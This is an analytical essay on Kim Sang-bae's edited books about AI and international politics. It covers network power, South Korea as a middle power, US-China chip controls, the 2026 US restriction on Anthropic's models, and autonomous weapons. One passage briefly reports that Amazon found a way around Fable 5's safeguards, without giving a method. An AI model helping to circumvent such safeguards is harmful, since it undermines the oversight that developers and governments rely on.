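# Kim Sang-bae's edited books on artificial intelligence and world politics

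## The books, their editor and their contributors

Kim Sang-bae (김상배, also written Sangbae Kim) is a South Korean political scientist who teaches at Seoul National University and studies how information technology changes relations between states. He has edited collections in which Korean scholars write on technology, security and diplomacy. Two collections connected with him are mainly about artificial intelligence (AI). 인공지능, 권력변환과 세계정치 (*Artificial Intelligence, Power Transformation and World Politics*) is from 2018. *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics*, a Korean collection of ten chapters, is dated 20 October 2025, and Kim wrote its first chapter. In 2020 he edited a book on military security and the "fourth industrial revolution", a common name in South Korea for the spread of AI, robotics and connected devices through the economy.

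### Kim's career and earlier books

Kim earned his first two degrees in diplomacy at Seoul National University, in 1989 and 1991, and a doctorate in political science at Indiana University in 2000. He has been a professor in Seoul since 2003 and has directed the university's centre for research on future warfare (미래전연구센터) since 2019. He was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022, and in 2023 he became head of two smaller academic societies, one for cyber security and one for information and world politics. These details come from the slides of a lecture he gave at a software-industry conference in December 2024, *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony") (Kim 2024). The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, lists his research interests as cyber security and digital diplomacy, US-China competition in information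 industries, and South Korea's diplomacy as a middle power.

The same slides list five of his own books, all from the Korean publisher Hanul. The first, from 2007, is on competition over standards in the computer industry, with Japan as its case. Its subtitle includes "Wintelism", which Kim uses for the hold that Windows and Intel had on the world's computer makers. The 2010 book applies a network perspective to the information revolution and has "power transformation" (권력변환) in its title, a term the AI volume used eight years later. The 2014 book, named after Arachne, the weaver of Greek myth, presents a network theory of world politics. The last two cover cyber security (2018) and the digital rivalry between the United States and China (2022).

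AI comes late in this list, but Kim was already interested in 2007 in who sets the standards on which everybody else has to build. In the 2024 lecture he described a sequence of dominant positions in software: Wintelism, then "Googlearchy" (the hold of Google and other large American platforms), then the contest between Android and Apple over mobile phones, and now AI, where American companies lead and Nvidia supplies the processors. In his account, the American position had challengers at each stage, from the Chinese version of the Linux operating system to Huawei's own system for phones.

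### Power as position in a network

Kim judges a state's power by the usual resources, such as soldiers, economic output, patents and chips, and also by its position in the network of relations among states. A small country can have more influence than its size suggests if two large groups both need it, and a large country may have less if others can bypass it. He describes the current change as a move from "resource power" to "network power".

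The clearest short statement of the idea is about cyber security. South Koreans traditionally call the United States, China, Japan and Russia the "four surrounding powers" (주변4강). Kim (2017), in *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* ("Four Neighbouring Networks in Cyber Security and South Korea"), changed the last syllable to make them four surrounding *networks* (주변4망), and treated each as a "network-state". He took three concepts from the sociology of social networks:

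- A structural hole is a gap between two groups that have few direct ties to each other.
- A broker is an actor with ties to both groups, who can carry information and proposals across the gap.
- Positional power is the influence that an actor gets from standing in such a place, whatever its own resources.

He then looked for the gaps at three levels. In Northeast Asia, the United States and China compete with each other. At the regional level, an Asia-Pacific grouping competes with an East Asian one over the design of cooperation, and at the global level, Western and non-Western states compete over norms. In his view, South Korea needs to understand the whole pattern before it chooses a policy.

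It is a little unclear how strongly Kim holds this view. In the article's English abstract, he ranks the pattern of relations above the capabilities and strategies of individual countries, but in the Korean abstract he says only that the pattern matters *as well as* those capabilities. The milder claim fits his later work better. In the 2024 lecture, he called AI a "game of scale" and warned that the ability to build Korean models and platforms would not be enough by itself. He was arguing for partnerships, but also admitting that size matters.

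Kim's own material shows that a gap between two camps is an opportunity for a broker only while both camps tolerate someone in the middle. When Washington pressed its allies over equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, buying 5G network hardware went from a technical and commercial matter for South Korea to a choice in foreign and security policy. Kim used the case in the lecture and asked what would happen to the country if a similar affair arose over AI. The position that gives a broker influence can also expose it to pressure from both sides, and the theory needs to explain when each happens.

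### What "middle power" means

Kim's network view matters most for states of South Korea's size, which he calls "middle powers." Scholars disagree about what the term means. Some use it for states that rank between the great and small powers in material capability, while others use it for states that act as good international citizens and support common institutions. Karim (2018), in *Middle Power, Status-Seeking, and Role Conceptions*, used Indonesia and South Korea to argue that middle power is instead a status that governments seek and try to earn by taking on particular roles.

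For Kim Sang-bae, "middle power" mainly describes a state's position. Such a state cannot set the international order alone but can influence it through its place among other states and its partnerships. *Korea's middle power diplomacy*, a collection he edited with Seungjoo Lee, approached the subject through coalition building. Dongwoo Kim's *South Korea as a Fourth Industrial Revolution Middle Power?* (2021) proposed a compatible framework, in which technology, networks and governance could let a state act as a middle power in a period of technological upheaval, and assessed South Korea on each factor.

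In the 2024 lecture, Kim Sang-bae used the concept to propose three tasks for South Korea's AI diplomacy. The country could act as a broker between closed AI systems, such as those of OpenAI and Google, and the open ones he associated with Meta and Alibaba. It could also build coalitions between rich and developing countries, for instance around models for languages with few speakers, and help write norms that fall between Western and non-Western positions. The publisher's description of the 2025 volume uses similar headings, covering South Korea's scale, its position between the United States and China, and its role in the international community. These headings correspond to the rival definitions of the concept, with scale matching the material definition, position matching Kim's, and role close to Karim's.

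### The 2018 volume and the 2020 volume

No catalogue record, bookseller's listing or later citation found so far establishes the publisher, contributors or chapters of 인공지능, 권력변환과 세계정치, or whether Cho Hyun-suk (조현석) should be listed before Kim as an editor. The book is easy to confuse with another collective work of the same year, Ha and Kim's (2018) *신흥 무대의 미중 경쟁* ("US-China Competition in the Emerging Stage"), which Hanul published and a Japanese library catalogue lists under Ha Young-sun and Kim.

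*4차 산업혁명과 신흥 군사안보* ("The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Emerging Military Security"; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) is much better documented, and its catalogue entry explicitly credits Kim as editor. Hanul published it in April 2020. The future-warfare centre that Kim directs supported the research in 2019. A 2016 grant from the education ministry and the National Research Foundation of Korea also funded it. The book's twelve contributors are Kim, Lee Jung-gu, Yoon Jung-hyun, Song Tae-eun, Seol In-hyo, Cha Jung-mi, Lee Jang-wook, Yun Min-woo, Choi Jung-hoon, Jang Ki-young, Lee Won-kyung and Cho Eun-jung.

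This book has the strongest link to the 2025 collection, published five years later. Its English subtitle ends with "the transformation of international politics", a phrase that also appears in the 2025 title. Three of the authors the catalogue lists for it, Kim, Yoon Jung-hyun and Song Tae-eun, also wrote for the 2025 volume.

### The 2025 volume

The 2025 collection has 320 pages. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne lists it without naming a publisher or an editor. Hanul is almost certainly the publisher, because the ISBN begins with the same publisher's number as Hanul's 2018 and 2020 books. Kim is likely the editor, though this is unconfirmed. His chapter comes straight after the introduction, outside the three parts that contain the other nine chapters, and an editor's chapter would normally go there.

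| Chapter | Contributor | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kim Sang-bae | AI geopolitics and South Korea, with a focus on US-China competition |
| **Part 1** | | **International political economy** |
| 2 | Lee Won-tae | The state and prospects of AI technology |
| 3 | Yoo In-tae | AI chips and US export controls |
| 4 | Lee Seung-ju | US-China competition and the platform economy |
| **Part 2** | | **Emerging security** |
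| 5 | Yoon Jung-hyun | AI and the security of emerging technologies |
| 6 | Lee Jong-jin | AI and cyber security |
| 7 | Jeong Heon-ju | AI and space security |
| **Part 3** | | **War, governance and international norms** |
| 8 | Yoon Dae-yeop | Defence AI and future warfare |
| 9 | Lee Soo-yeon | The global governance of AI regulation |
| 10 | Song Tae-eun | International norms and multilateral diplomacy on AI risks |

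Lee Seung-ju, also romanized as Seungjoo Lee, edited the middle-power collection with Kim. The listing has no affiliations for the ten contributors. In December 2021 a Yoon Jung-hyun, presumably the same person, was a senior researcher at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a South Korean government research body. He contributed that month to Park, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *세계질서의 재편과 신한반도체제* ("The Reordering of the World and a New Korean Peninsula System"). The affiliations of the other eight are unconfirmed.

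Kim's chapter follows the plan of a lecture he gave ten months earlier. The lecture divided the contest between the United States and China into technology and platforms, regulation and discourse, and diplomacy and arms, and then turned to the tasks of a middle power. The chapter has the same four headings in the same order. The volume's three parts broadly match this division too, although the last part covers both rules and war, and security has a separate part.

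Kim's influence on the other chapters is easiest to see in Yoon Jung-hyun's, which uses the "emerging security" (신흥안보) framework. This is the view that small, everyday risks can grow and combine until they become matters of national security. In the lecture, Kim said that small events accumulate until they make a difference in quality, then the issue links up with others and finally becomes geopolitical. Yoon's chapter has sections on the change from quantity to quality, issue linkage and emergence. (The listing's English has "quality telephony" for the first because the Korean words for "conversion" and "telephone" sound and look alike.)

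### Whose claims are whose

Most of the detailed public description of the 2025 volume comes from the publisher and is unsigned. It attributes positions to "the book" that may belong to only one chapter, and two of these positions conflict. In a passage on war, the publisher writes that military AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is impossible to regulate. In a later passage on governance, it writes that international norms can manage an AI race that is getting out of control. Contributors to a collection can disagree, and neither passage is evidence of what Kim himself thinks.

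In an extract from chapter 1, Kim calls AI a general-purpose technology, usable in nearly every sector, which strengthens people's intellectual as well as physical abilities and drives growth in the wider economy. He also reports a growing perception that the winners in AI will become the future hegemons, which is a weaker claim than forecasting that they will.

One passage in the publisher's unsigned text can be traced to Kim with some confidence, because it matches a slide from his 2024 lecture almost point for point. It defines the US-China contest as one over technology, standards, platforms, regulation, security discourse and norms, and finally over success in diplomacy and war. The match is looser on domestic policy. The publisher complains that South Korea's institutions lean towards regulating AI when they should promote it, whereas Kim spoke in the lecture of a model that balances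 regulation and innovation.

The listing also includes signed extracts from three contributors. Yoo In-tae writes that American export controls on AI chips became broader and more detailed as officials learned, and Jeong Heon-ju discusses President Trump's January 2025 order for a new missile defence system. Lee Soo-yeon's extract, a middle-power argument, is the closest to Kim's own concerns. She argues that South Korea has real AI capabilities but lacks the scale of the United States or China, and should therefore strengthen its voice through an existing forum, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

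### What the books cover

The 2020 book is entirely about military security. The 2025 collection has one chapter on war, though military questions also come up in the chapters on space and chips and in Kim's own chapter. Three chapters cover the economy of AI and two cover rules. Rivalry between the United States and China, the subject of a 2018 book, now frames the whole collection. No chapter is about work or employment; the publisher's text mentions the labour market once, in a sentence on how AI may change society.

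For the 2018 AI volume, the comparison can use only the title and date. The title links AI to power transformation, meaning a change in what power consists of, who holds it and how it works. The book predates nearly all the AI developments that the publisher of the 2025 volume highlights: Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, models that reason step by step, and the shock that the Chinese company DeepSeek caused in early 2025 when it built a strong model cheaply despite American export controls.

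## Artificial intelligence as a source of national power

In a power shift, the same kind of power passes from one state to another, while a power transformation changes what power consists of, who holds it and how it works. Kim's 2024 lecture lists earlier contests over leading industries that can illustrate both. The first was between Britain and the United States in electrical engineering, consumer durables and cars in the early twentieth century. The United States overtook Britain, but industrial output counted in much the same way for both countries, so this was a power shift. Wintelism fits the definition of a power transformation because Microsoft and Intel set specifications that manufacturers everywhere had to follow, and a country could not escape them by building more factories.

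In the lecture, Kim linked AI to five changes: from resource power to network power, from traditional to emerging security, from the nation-state to the "network state", from the American era to a new one, and from an international order to a "post-international" one. Only the end of the American era would be a power shift, and Kim put a question mark after it.

Kim and Shin (2026), in *디지털 국가책략의 개념화* ("Conceptualising Digital Statecraft"), reduce the list to a joint change in power, statehood and order. They argue that almost no theoretical work on statecraft starts from such a change. The three changes are hard to separate. If a company gains power by controlling who can use its AI model, a government has to act through that company, and rules that bind only states will leave part of that power unregulated.

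### From a lead in AI to hegemony

Kim's chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics* connects AI to hegemony through a chain of premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. It augments people's intellect as well as their physical abilities.
3. It drives growth in the economy, in industry and in other social systems.
4. A lead in AI therefore spreads to the economy, the military and the making of rules.
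5. The winner in AI may therefore become the hegemon.

Kim states the first three outright. His account of what the United States and China are competing over implies that a lead in AI brings a lead elsewhere, and he reports the conclusion as an increasingly common view.

AI is widely accepted to be a general-purpose technology, which makes a lead in it harder to keep. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's introduction to a set of short papers on AI in international relations, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thinks that the rapid civilian spread of AI weakens the advantage of moving first. Nuclear technology, by comparison, stayed in few hands.

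Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the premise about human intellect. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, describes the company's Mythos 5 model as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Evidence on economic growth is less direct. Kim Kyung-jin, a former member of South Korea's parliament, wrote in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* ("Scattered GPUs Cannot Protect AI Sovereignty", 2026) that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital investment for the year. That figure shows what the companies expect from AI but doesn't measure growth in the wider economy.

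The weakest step is the inference that a country leading in AI will lead in everything else. In *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, Sung-han Kim (2026), a former South Korean national security adviser, argued that winning the race now depends on turning AI into national power rather than on inventing better models. If he is right, a country can invent the best models and still lose to one that puts them to use. Writing about war in Baele and Bukhari's collection, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen make the related point that institutions and social factors will probably shape AI's geopolitical effects more than the technology will.

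A ranking by Boston Consulting Group gives this view some support. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* ("South Korea Pours 9.4 Trillion Won into Becoming an AI Top-Three Power; What Are Its Rivals' Strategies?"), reports that the firm assessed more than 75 countries and regions on 33 indicators. Singapore was among the seven in the top group, although an official at its economic development agency said the country is not suited to developing the most capable "frontier" models. South Korea and Japan entered the group for the first time. However, the ranking is partly based on the assumption that deployment matters, because it includes readiness to spread AI through the economy. South Korea's rise is still notable because in 2024 Kim Sang-bae had placed the country sixth in AI technology but described its use of AI as very low.

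Invention still matters when only one or two models have a valuable ability, because their owners or the owners' governments can stop others from deploying them.

The belief that AI decides hegemony is older than Kim's chapter. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with Vladimir Putin's September 2017 remark that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world". The belief can have effects even if it is wrong. Baele and Bukhari note that fear of a rival's head start already adds to tension between the major powers, and that American and Chinese strategy documents each name the other country as a competitor.

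### The layers of US-China competition

Kim's lecture has examples for each of the three layers of the contest between the United States and China.

| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and platforms | AI Initiative of 2019; Nvidia's chips; models from OpenAI, Google and Meta | AI development plan of 2017; models from Alibaba and other large platforms |
| Regulation and discourse | 2024 law against TikTok; limits on Chinese use of American cloud services | Restrictions on ChatGPT; promotion of a domestic AI ecosystem |
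| Diplomacy and arms | Work through the G7, NATO and smaller alliances; controls on exports with military uses | Work through the Belt and Road, BRICS and the United Nations; a global governance initiative in 2023 |

On technology, Kim asked whether China could turn quantity into quality. He judged that it had caught up in applied technology but remained weak in the underlying science. The United States also led because it was central to the network, with developers elsewhere building on American platforms. In 2021, 10 per cent of the users of GitHub, an American site for sharing code, were Chinese.

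Governments compete in regulation and discourse over what counts as a danger. The US government can present a Chinese app as a threat to American data, and the Chinese government can present an American chatbot as a threat to the stability of its regime. A government that persuades other countries to accept its description also gains a reason to keep its rival's products out of those countries' markets. In diplomacy and arms, governments compete over allies, export controls and military uses of AI.

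Kim's lecture offers no rule for weighing these layers against each other. If a state led a rival in chips but had fewer people abroad using its models, it would be unclear which state was ahead overall. The layers are more useful for following how a dispute spreads. For example, a government may declare a commercial chip a security risk and then need help from allies to control its sale.

### Chip controls and open-weight models

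American controls on AI chips went through all of these stages. In the 2025 volume, Yoo In-tae describes the Biden administration's policy as directed mainly at China and particularly at advanced chips with military uses. Washington wanted to protect national security and win its strategic competition with Beijing. He reads the growing breadth and detail of the rules as a sign that Washington sees advanced AI chips as a core national interest.

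According to the publisher's description of the volume, American officials expected the controls to delay China and widen the technological gap. Critics reply that the controls reduced foreign demand for American chips and pushed other countries to look for alternatives. When Washington restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, China's own chip industry grew, and companies such as ByteDance and Tencent turned to Huawei's processors. Kim had anticipated the objection in his lecture, where he called it the "reverse effect of blockade".

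The objection is convincing for chips, because companies that cannot buy one supplier's product have a direct reason to buy another's. It is weaker for models. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that the controls had not prevented a Chinese company from building a strong model, but it might have built a better one with more chips. At a newspaper roundtable in October 2026, Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cyber security, estimated that Chinese models had reached about 90 per cent of the American level (Nam, 2026, *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*). He added that American restrictions on equipment, together with weak demand at home, still limited China's ability to develop and deploy AI. These are one expert's estimates, but they suggest that the controls reduced China's computing power without preserving a large American lead in models.

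Chinese companies have also gained users abroad with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nam reports that these models have given China a growing presence in the consumer market. Lee Jun-seok, a member of South Korea's parliament, said at the roundtable that Chinese models have an overwhelming cost advantage, particularly in inference, which means running a trained model.

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off a customer, and its government can order it to do so. The developer of an open-weight model gains users, and perhaps influence over what others build, but nobody can take the model back once customers have downloaded it. China could therefore lead in adoption abroad by releasing open-weight models, without holding the kind of power that Washington has over American models.

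### Old theories and new ones

In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode (2024) asked whether scholars need new frameworks for such developments. She reviewed the literature and found four main subjects: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Most authors use established ideas. Strategic studies, for example, largely adds AI to existing theories of competition between states. Some of its scholars treat technology as a neutral tool, while others treat it as a force with its own logic, to which governments can only adapt. Kim's premises lean towards the second view, although he leaves more room for diplomacy than that view implies.

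Bode also found newer work that extends the old frameworks by rethinking what technology is, questioning the idea of an AI arms race and looking more closely at who takes part in governing AI. The last matters most for power transformation, because a theory limited to what states own leaves out the companies that control access to models.

Baele and Bukhari are more sceptical about change in the international system. They judge that AI has so far accentuated existing gaps and rivalries, mainly helping states that are already dominant and putting more pressure on smaller states to join a camp. That conclusion goes against a strong version of power transformation, in which new actors displace old ones. They reached it before the models of 2025 and 2026 appeared, and said it was too early for a definitive answer.

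A weaker claim fits both their findings and later events, namely that the same states can remain the most powerful while the means of power change from owning resources to controlling access. Kim developed his network theory well before the current AI boom, and it already allows for this change, so AI seems to require extending existing theory more than creating a new one.

### Scale, position and role

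The description of the 2025 volume sets out three choices for South Korea, under the headings of scale, position and role.

On scale, the question is whether South Korea should try to lead or find a niche. Kim Kyung-jin favours trying to lead but acknowledges the odds against it. The four American companies plan to invest more than 1,000 trillion won, over a hundred times the 9.4 trillion won that South Korea's science ministry has for AI in 2027. The government has secured 35,000 GPUs, the processors that train AI models, and plans to have 50,000 by 2028. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon has said that 10,000 GPUs of Nvidia's B200 class in one place would be enough to attempt a model at the level of Mythos. South Korea's GPUs, however, are spread among telecom companies, platforms and research institutes. Kim Kyung-jin therefore proposes a joint government-industry company to pool money,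 chips, data and staff.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) proposes specialisation as one path for middle powers with industrial strengths. A country would concentrate on one segment of the AI supply chain until others cannot do without it. For South Korea the obvious candidate is memory chips, and at the roundtable Lim added power infrastructure and energy storage. A niche costs less than a frontier model and gives the country something to bargain with, but the country still depends on others for the models.

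Position means choosing between closed and open AI ecosystems. In 2024 Kim placed both American and Chinese companies, including Meta and Alibaba, on the open side. Nam describes a sharper division in late 2026, with South Korea between American frontier models and Chinese open-weight ones. At the roundtable, Sung-han Kim suggested that South Korea could cooperate with China on consumer AI but not on technologies with military uses, and consult Washington about the boundary between the two. Lee Jun-seok warned against excluding China for the sake of closer cooperation with Washington.

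The divide between closed and open models only roughly matches the one between the two countries. In Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*, a HyperAccel executive points out that some Chinese models already restrict foreign use.

As for its role, South Korea has to decide its position on AI security and help form global ethical standards for AI. This takes fewer resources than the other choices, but a government that depends on a few foreign suppliers will find it harder to press for rules those suppliers dislike.

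### Digital statecraft and the access cut of June 2026

Kim and Shin try to join these choices into one strategy. By statecraft they mean both governing at home and acting abroad, with the aim of shaping a new order as well as making deals within the existing one. Its digital form has three elements:

- Reading the times (독시, *doksi*) is insight into how the age is changing.
- Self-strengthening (자강, *jagang*) is building the state's own capacity.
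- Harnessing power (용세, *yongse*) is the strategic use of the state's network of relations.

Events in June 2026 tested all three. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use its Mythos models to find weaknesses in software. On 2 June the company expanded the project to include Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the government's Korea Internet & Security Agency, among others. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 together with Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards for general use.

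On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, including Americans.

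Kim Kyung-jin wrote in his column that the control ended after 18 days, which Anthropic's own account confirms. Washington lifted the control on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, independently reported both the control and the return of access. This did not settle everything for South Korea, because on 30 June only a set of American organisations had Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its international partners with the US government.

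The immediate damage in South Korea was small. Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation* reports that the Korean companies were too new to the project to be using the model actively. The political lesson mattered more, because an ally had lost access through a decision it had no part in.

Kim's December 2024 slides had already mentioned export controls on large language models, alongside his question about a Huawei-style affair over AI. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI policy, also said people had worried about such controls before. The science ministry nevertheless spent the first days after the ban verifying the facts, so the earlier warning had apparently not led to a ready plan.

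South Korea's science ministry had joined an OpenAI access programme on 26 May, but according to Ko (2026), in *US tightens AI export controls, extending restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, it could not obtain the company's new GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI had limited the early release to a few partners at the US government's request. Japan responded to the loss of Anthropic's models by seeking more contact with OpenAI and Google. Dealing with several companies protects a country against problems at one of them, but not against US restrictions, because all three answer to the US government.

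**Self-strengthening.** South Korea was already funding domestic foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. On 2 December parliament approved a 2027 budget of 29.7 trillion won for the science ministry. Kim Dong-won reports that 9.4 trillion won of this, about 32 per cent, is for AI and will fund domestic models, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in industry, to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. This is the country's largest AI budget ever, but it covers both trying to lead in AI and deploying it. Lim expects it to be extremely difficult for domestic models to replace the leading foreign ones, and sees the project mainly as a way to develop the industry.

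A domestic model weaker than Mythos could still be useful, because government offices and the armed forces could keep working with it if a foreign supplier cut them off. Kim Kyung-jin asks for a separate share of computing power for defence for this reason. The budget is more likely to provide this kind of backup than to produce a frontier model.

Lim wants South Korea to use its strength in chips to become a trusted partner, since no advanced model can run without them. The events of June showed that this leverage is limited. Samsung and SK hynix supply much of the hardware for AI and had invested in Anthropic, yet they lost access to its models along with everyone else. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June and signed a memorandum with the science ministry while its models were still offline. Good relations with the company could not restore service because only Washington could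 permit it.

South Korea's ties may have contributed to the U.S. block on foreign access. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report, based on unnamed officials, that Washington imposed the block after finding a South Korean telecom company with suspected links to China among Mythos's users. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which draws on reporting by Wired, gives a different sequence. The White House first had Anthropic revoke SK Telecom's access, without threatening export controls. The controls came later, after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also attributes the controls to Amazon's finding.

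SK Telecom denies any ties to China. It had seven employees and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have large Chinese interests. Kim and Shin recommend using a network of relations as a source of strength. A South Korean conglomerate's network includes business in China, which Washington can treat as a reason to withhold access.

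## What AI changes in war, security and work

### Automated, unmanned and autonomous weapons

An automated system carries out steps that its designers fixed in advance. An unmanned system has nobody on board, though a pilot may steer it remotely. Under the US Defense Department's definition, cited in Stanford FSI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further input from a human operator. A remotely piloted drone is therefore unmanned but not autonomous.

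Autonomy also comes in degrees. In *인공지능(AI)과 신흥기술안보, 그리고 데이터안보* ("AI, Emerging-Technology Security and Data Security", 2024), Kim Jun-yeon and Park Gang-min of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute divide a decision into four steps: observing, judging, deciding and acting. AI can take over any of them. Software that finds targets for an officer to approve covers only the first two. Kim and Park also describe "accidental autonomy", in which people do not understand the decisions a machine makes. This can happen in a system that nobody intended to be autonomous. In their example, the pilots did not understand the software behind the Boeing 737 Max crash of 2019.

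Yoon Dae-yeop's chapter in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of International Politics* has a section on automation, unmanned systems and the move to defence AI. The next headings cover the origins of that move in Project Maven, the digital foundations of defence AI and the lessons of the Russia-Ukraine war. Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 by using machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. In a history that starts there, military AI is first a way of handling data and only later a kind of weapon.

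Kim Sang-bae takes a similar view of future war. In his 2024 lecture, he listed drones, deepfakes (realistic forgeries of a person's image or voice), and an American project to connect data from all the armed services.

South Korea's own programme also fits this pattern. The defence ministry reviewed its AI policy in November 2025 (Ministry of National Defense, *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation*, 2025). In August 2026 it was preparing to start 20 projects at a cost of 40 billion won. According to Kim Kwan-yong's *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation* (2026), the projects adapt civilian AI for drones, health care and cyber security, among other uses. One is a system for commanding different types of drones together.

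### Evidence from recent wars

Observers disagree about how much autonomy weapons have on the battlefield. CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges* reports that drones in the Russia-Ukraine war used AI to recognise targets and carry out automated strikes, and that AI helped identify targets in the war between Israel and Hamas. GIGA (2026), a publication of a German research institute, makes the stronger claim that autonomous weapons are operating in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and that they cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in cities.

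Other accounts are more cautious. Analysts found a Russian KUB-BLA, a drone that waits over an area and then dives onto a target, in Kyiv in March 2022. Air University's *LAWS on LAWS Regulating the Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that nobody had confirmed its use in a fully autonomous mode. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* cites Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Washington think tank CSIS, who judged that Ukraine was pursuing fully autonomous forces but did not yet have them.

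Part of the disagreement is probably about definitions. A drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres towards a target its operator chose is autonomous in some accounts and not in others. Outsiders also find autonomy hard to check, because they can rarely tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program picked the target.

The clearest figures on speed come from the American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026. Lee (2026), in *From Target Detection to Strike with Zero Delay*, cites the two militaries' announcements that they hit about 1,000 Iranian military facilities a day early in the campaign, and more than 5,500 targets by 11 March. A thousand a day is about one every 86 seconds. That pace helps explain why commanders want software to find and rank targets, and why human approval could become a formality, although officers can spend longer than 86 seconds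 on each target because many teams can work at once. The figures do not include how many targets AI found, or how many of those were mistakes.

Kim himself worries about failures that hurt the weapon's owner. Kim (2023), in *The Evolution of Cyber Security*, warns that an enemy could hack a weapon built for autonomous combat and aim it at friendly forces. Accidents could also happen without an attack, since larger and more complex software can fail in more ways. If he is right, armed forces have a selfish reason for restraint, whatever they think of the ethics.

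### Precise weapons and nuclear deterrence

In his 2024 lecture, Kim contrasted an international order based on nuclear weapons with one based on AI. The publisher's description of the 2025 volume includes an argument about how the two might combine. A state that can answer a nuclear threat only with its own nuclear weapons must choose between using them and giving way. Very precise non-nuclear weapons, such as AI-guided hypersonic missiles, would give it another way to retaliate. Demonstrating this ability in advance would make nuclear confrontation less likely.

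The publisher does not explain why the extra option should deter anyone. The standard explanation in deterrence theory is that a threat works only if the other side believes it, and a state is more likely to carry out a threat that does not require it to start a nuclear war. This matters particularly to South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons and faces a neighbour that has them.

A missile precise enough to destroy a launcher in retaliation can also destroy it in a first strike. An adversary that fears this has reason to hide its launchers, fire early in a crisis or delegate the decision to fire. In his 2023 article, Kim discusses "left of launch", which means disabling missiles by cyber or electronic attack before they take off. He cites a British newspaper's report that North Korea kept moving its launch sites in the early 2010s, and appears to connect this with American attacks of that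 kind.

Missile defence can add to the fear. In an extract from the 2025 volume, Jeong Heon-ju explains that earlier American defences were mainly meant to stop missiles from rogue states and accidental or unauthorised launches. President Trump's January 2025 order called for a system that could also stop missiles from powers equal or nearly equal to the United States, with sensors in space and large numbers of interceptors. A rival facing both precise missiles and such a system might doubt that enough of its own weapons would survive an attack and get through.

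According to the publisher's text, AI could also create security dilemmas beyond human control if it becomes able to make strategic and tactical decisions in battle. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which arms itself in response and frightens the first. Leaders can sometimes stop this process by talking or holding back, but they would have little chance to do so if each side's software reacted to the other's within seconds.

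The two passages are compatible, because the first is about having a precise weapon and the second is about who decides to use it. A government could buy the missiles and leave the decision with people. In a crisis, though, fear of losing its missiles would push each government towards faster decisions, and so towards automation. Kim adds that nuclear command systems were partly analogue in the Cold War but now run on networks, which makes hacking more dangerous.

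Research has not settled whether autonomous weapons help deterrence. *Swords and Shields* finds that armed forces have mostly used them for tactical defence, but that their net effect on attack and defence depends on factors such as how they are used and how reliable they are. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* argues that they greatly reduce the casualties, expense and political damage of using force. This could make a threat easier to believe, which helps deterrence, but could also make leaders readier to fight. *Security Effects of Emerging Military Technologies*, from the South Korean foreign-policy institute IFANS, judges that new weapons are undermining strategic stability.

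The deterrence argument is most convincing when the adversary is confident its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. It is less convincing for the Korean Peninsula because North Korea has far fewer nuclear weapons than Russia or China, and so has more reason to fear losing them.

### How a small risk becomes a security problem

The usual division between military and "non-traditional" security makes little sense to Kim when a virus can kill as surely as a gun. His alternative, emerging security, borrows from complexity theory, in which "emergence" means that many small interactions produce a larger order that nobody planned. Ants build a mound this way. In a keynote lecture to a Japanese-South Korean forum in April 2023, Kim described how a safety problem can grow into a security problem in three steps:

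1. Incidents multiply until the problem changes in kind. A few people with influenza do not concern national security, but an infection that spreads through the whole country does.
2. The problem becomes linked to other issues. The COVID-19 pandemic began as a matter for health services and then disrupted the economy and daily life.
3. The problem enters relations between states. Governments closed their borders during the pandemic, and the great powers began to compete over it.

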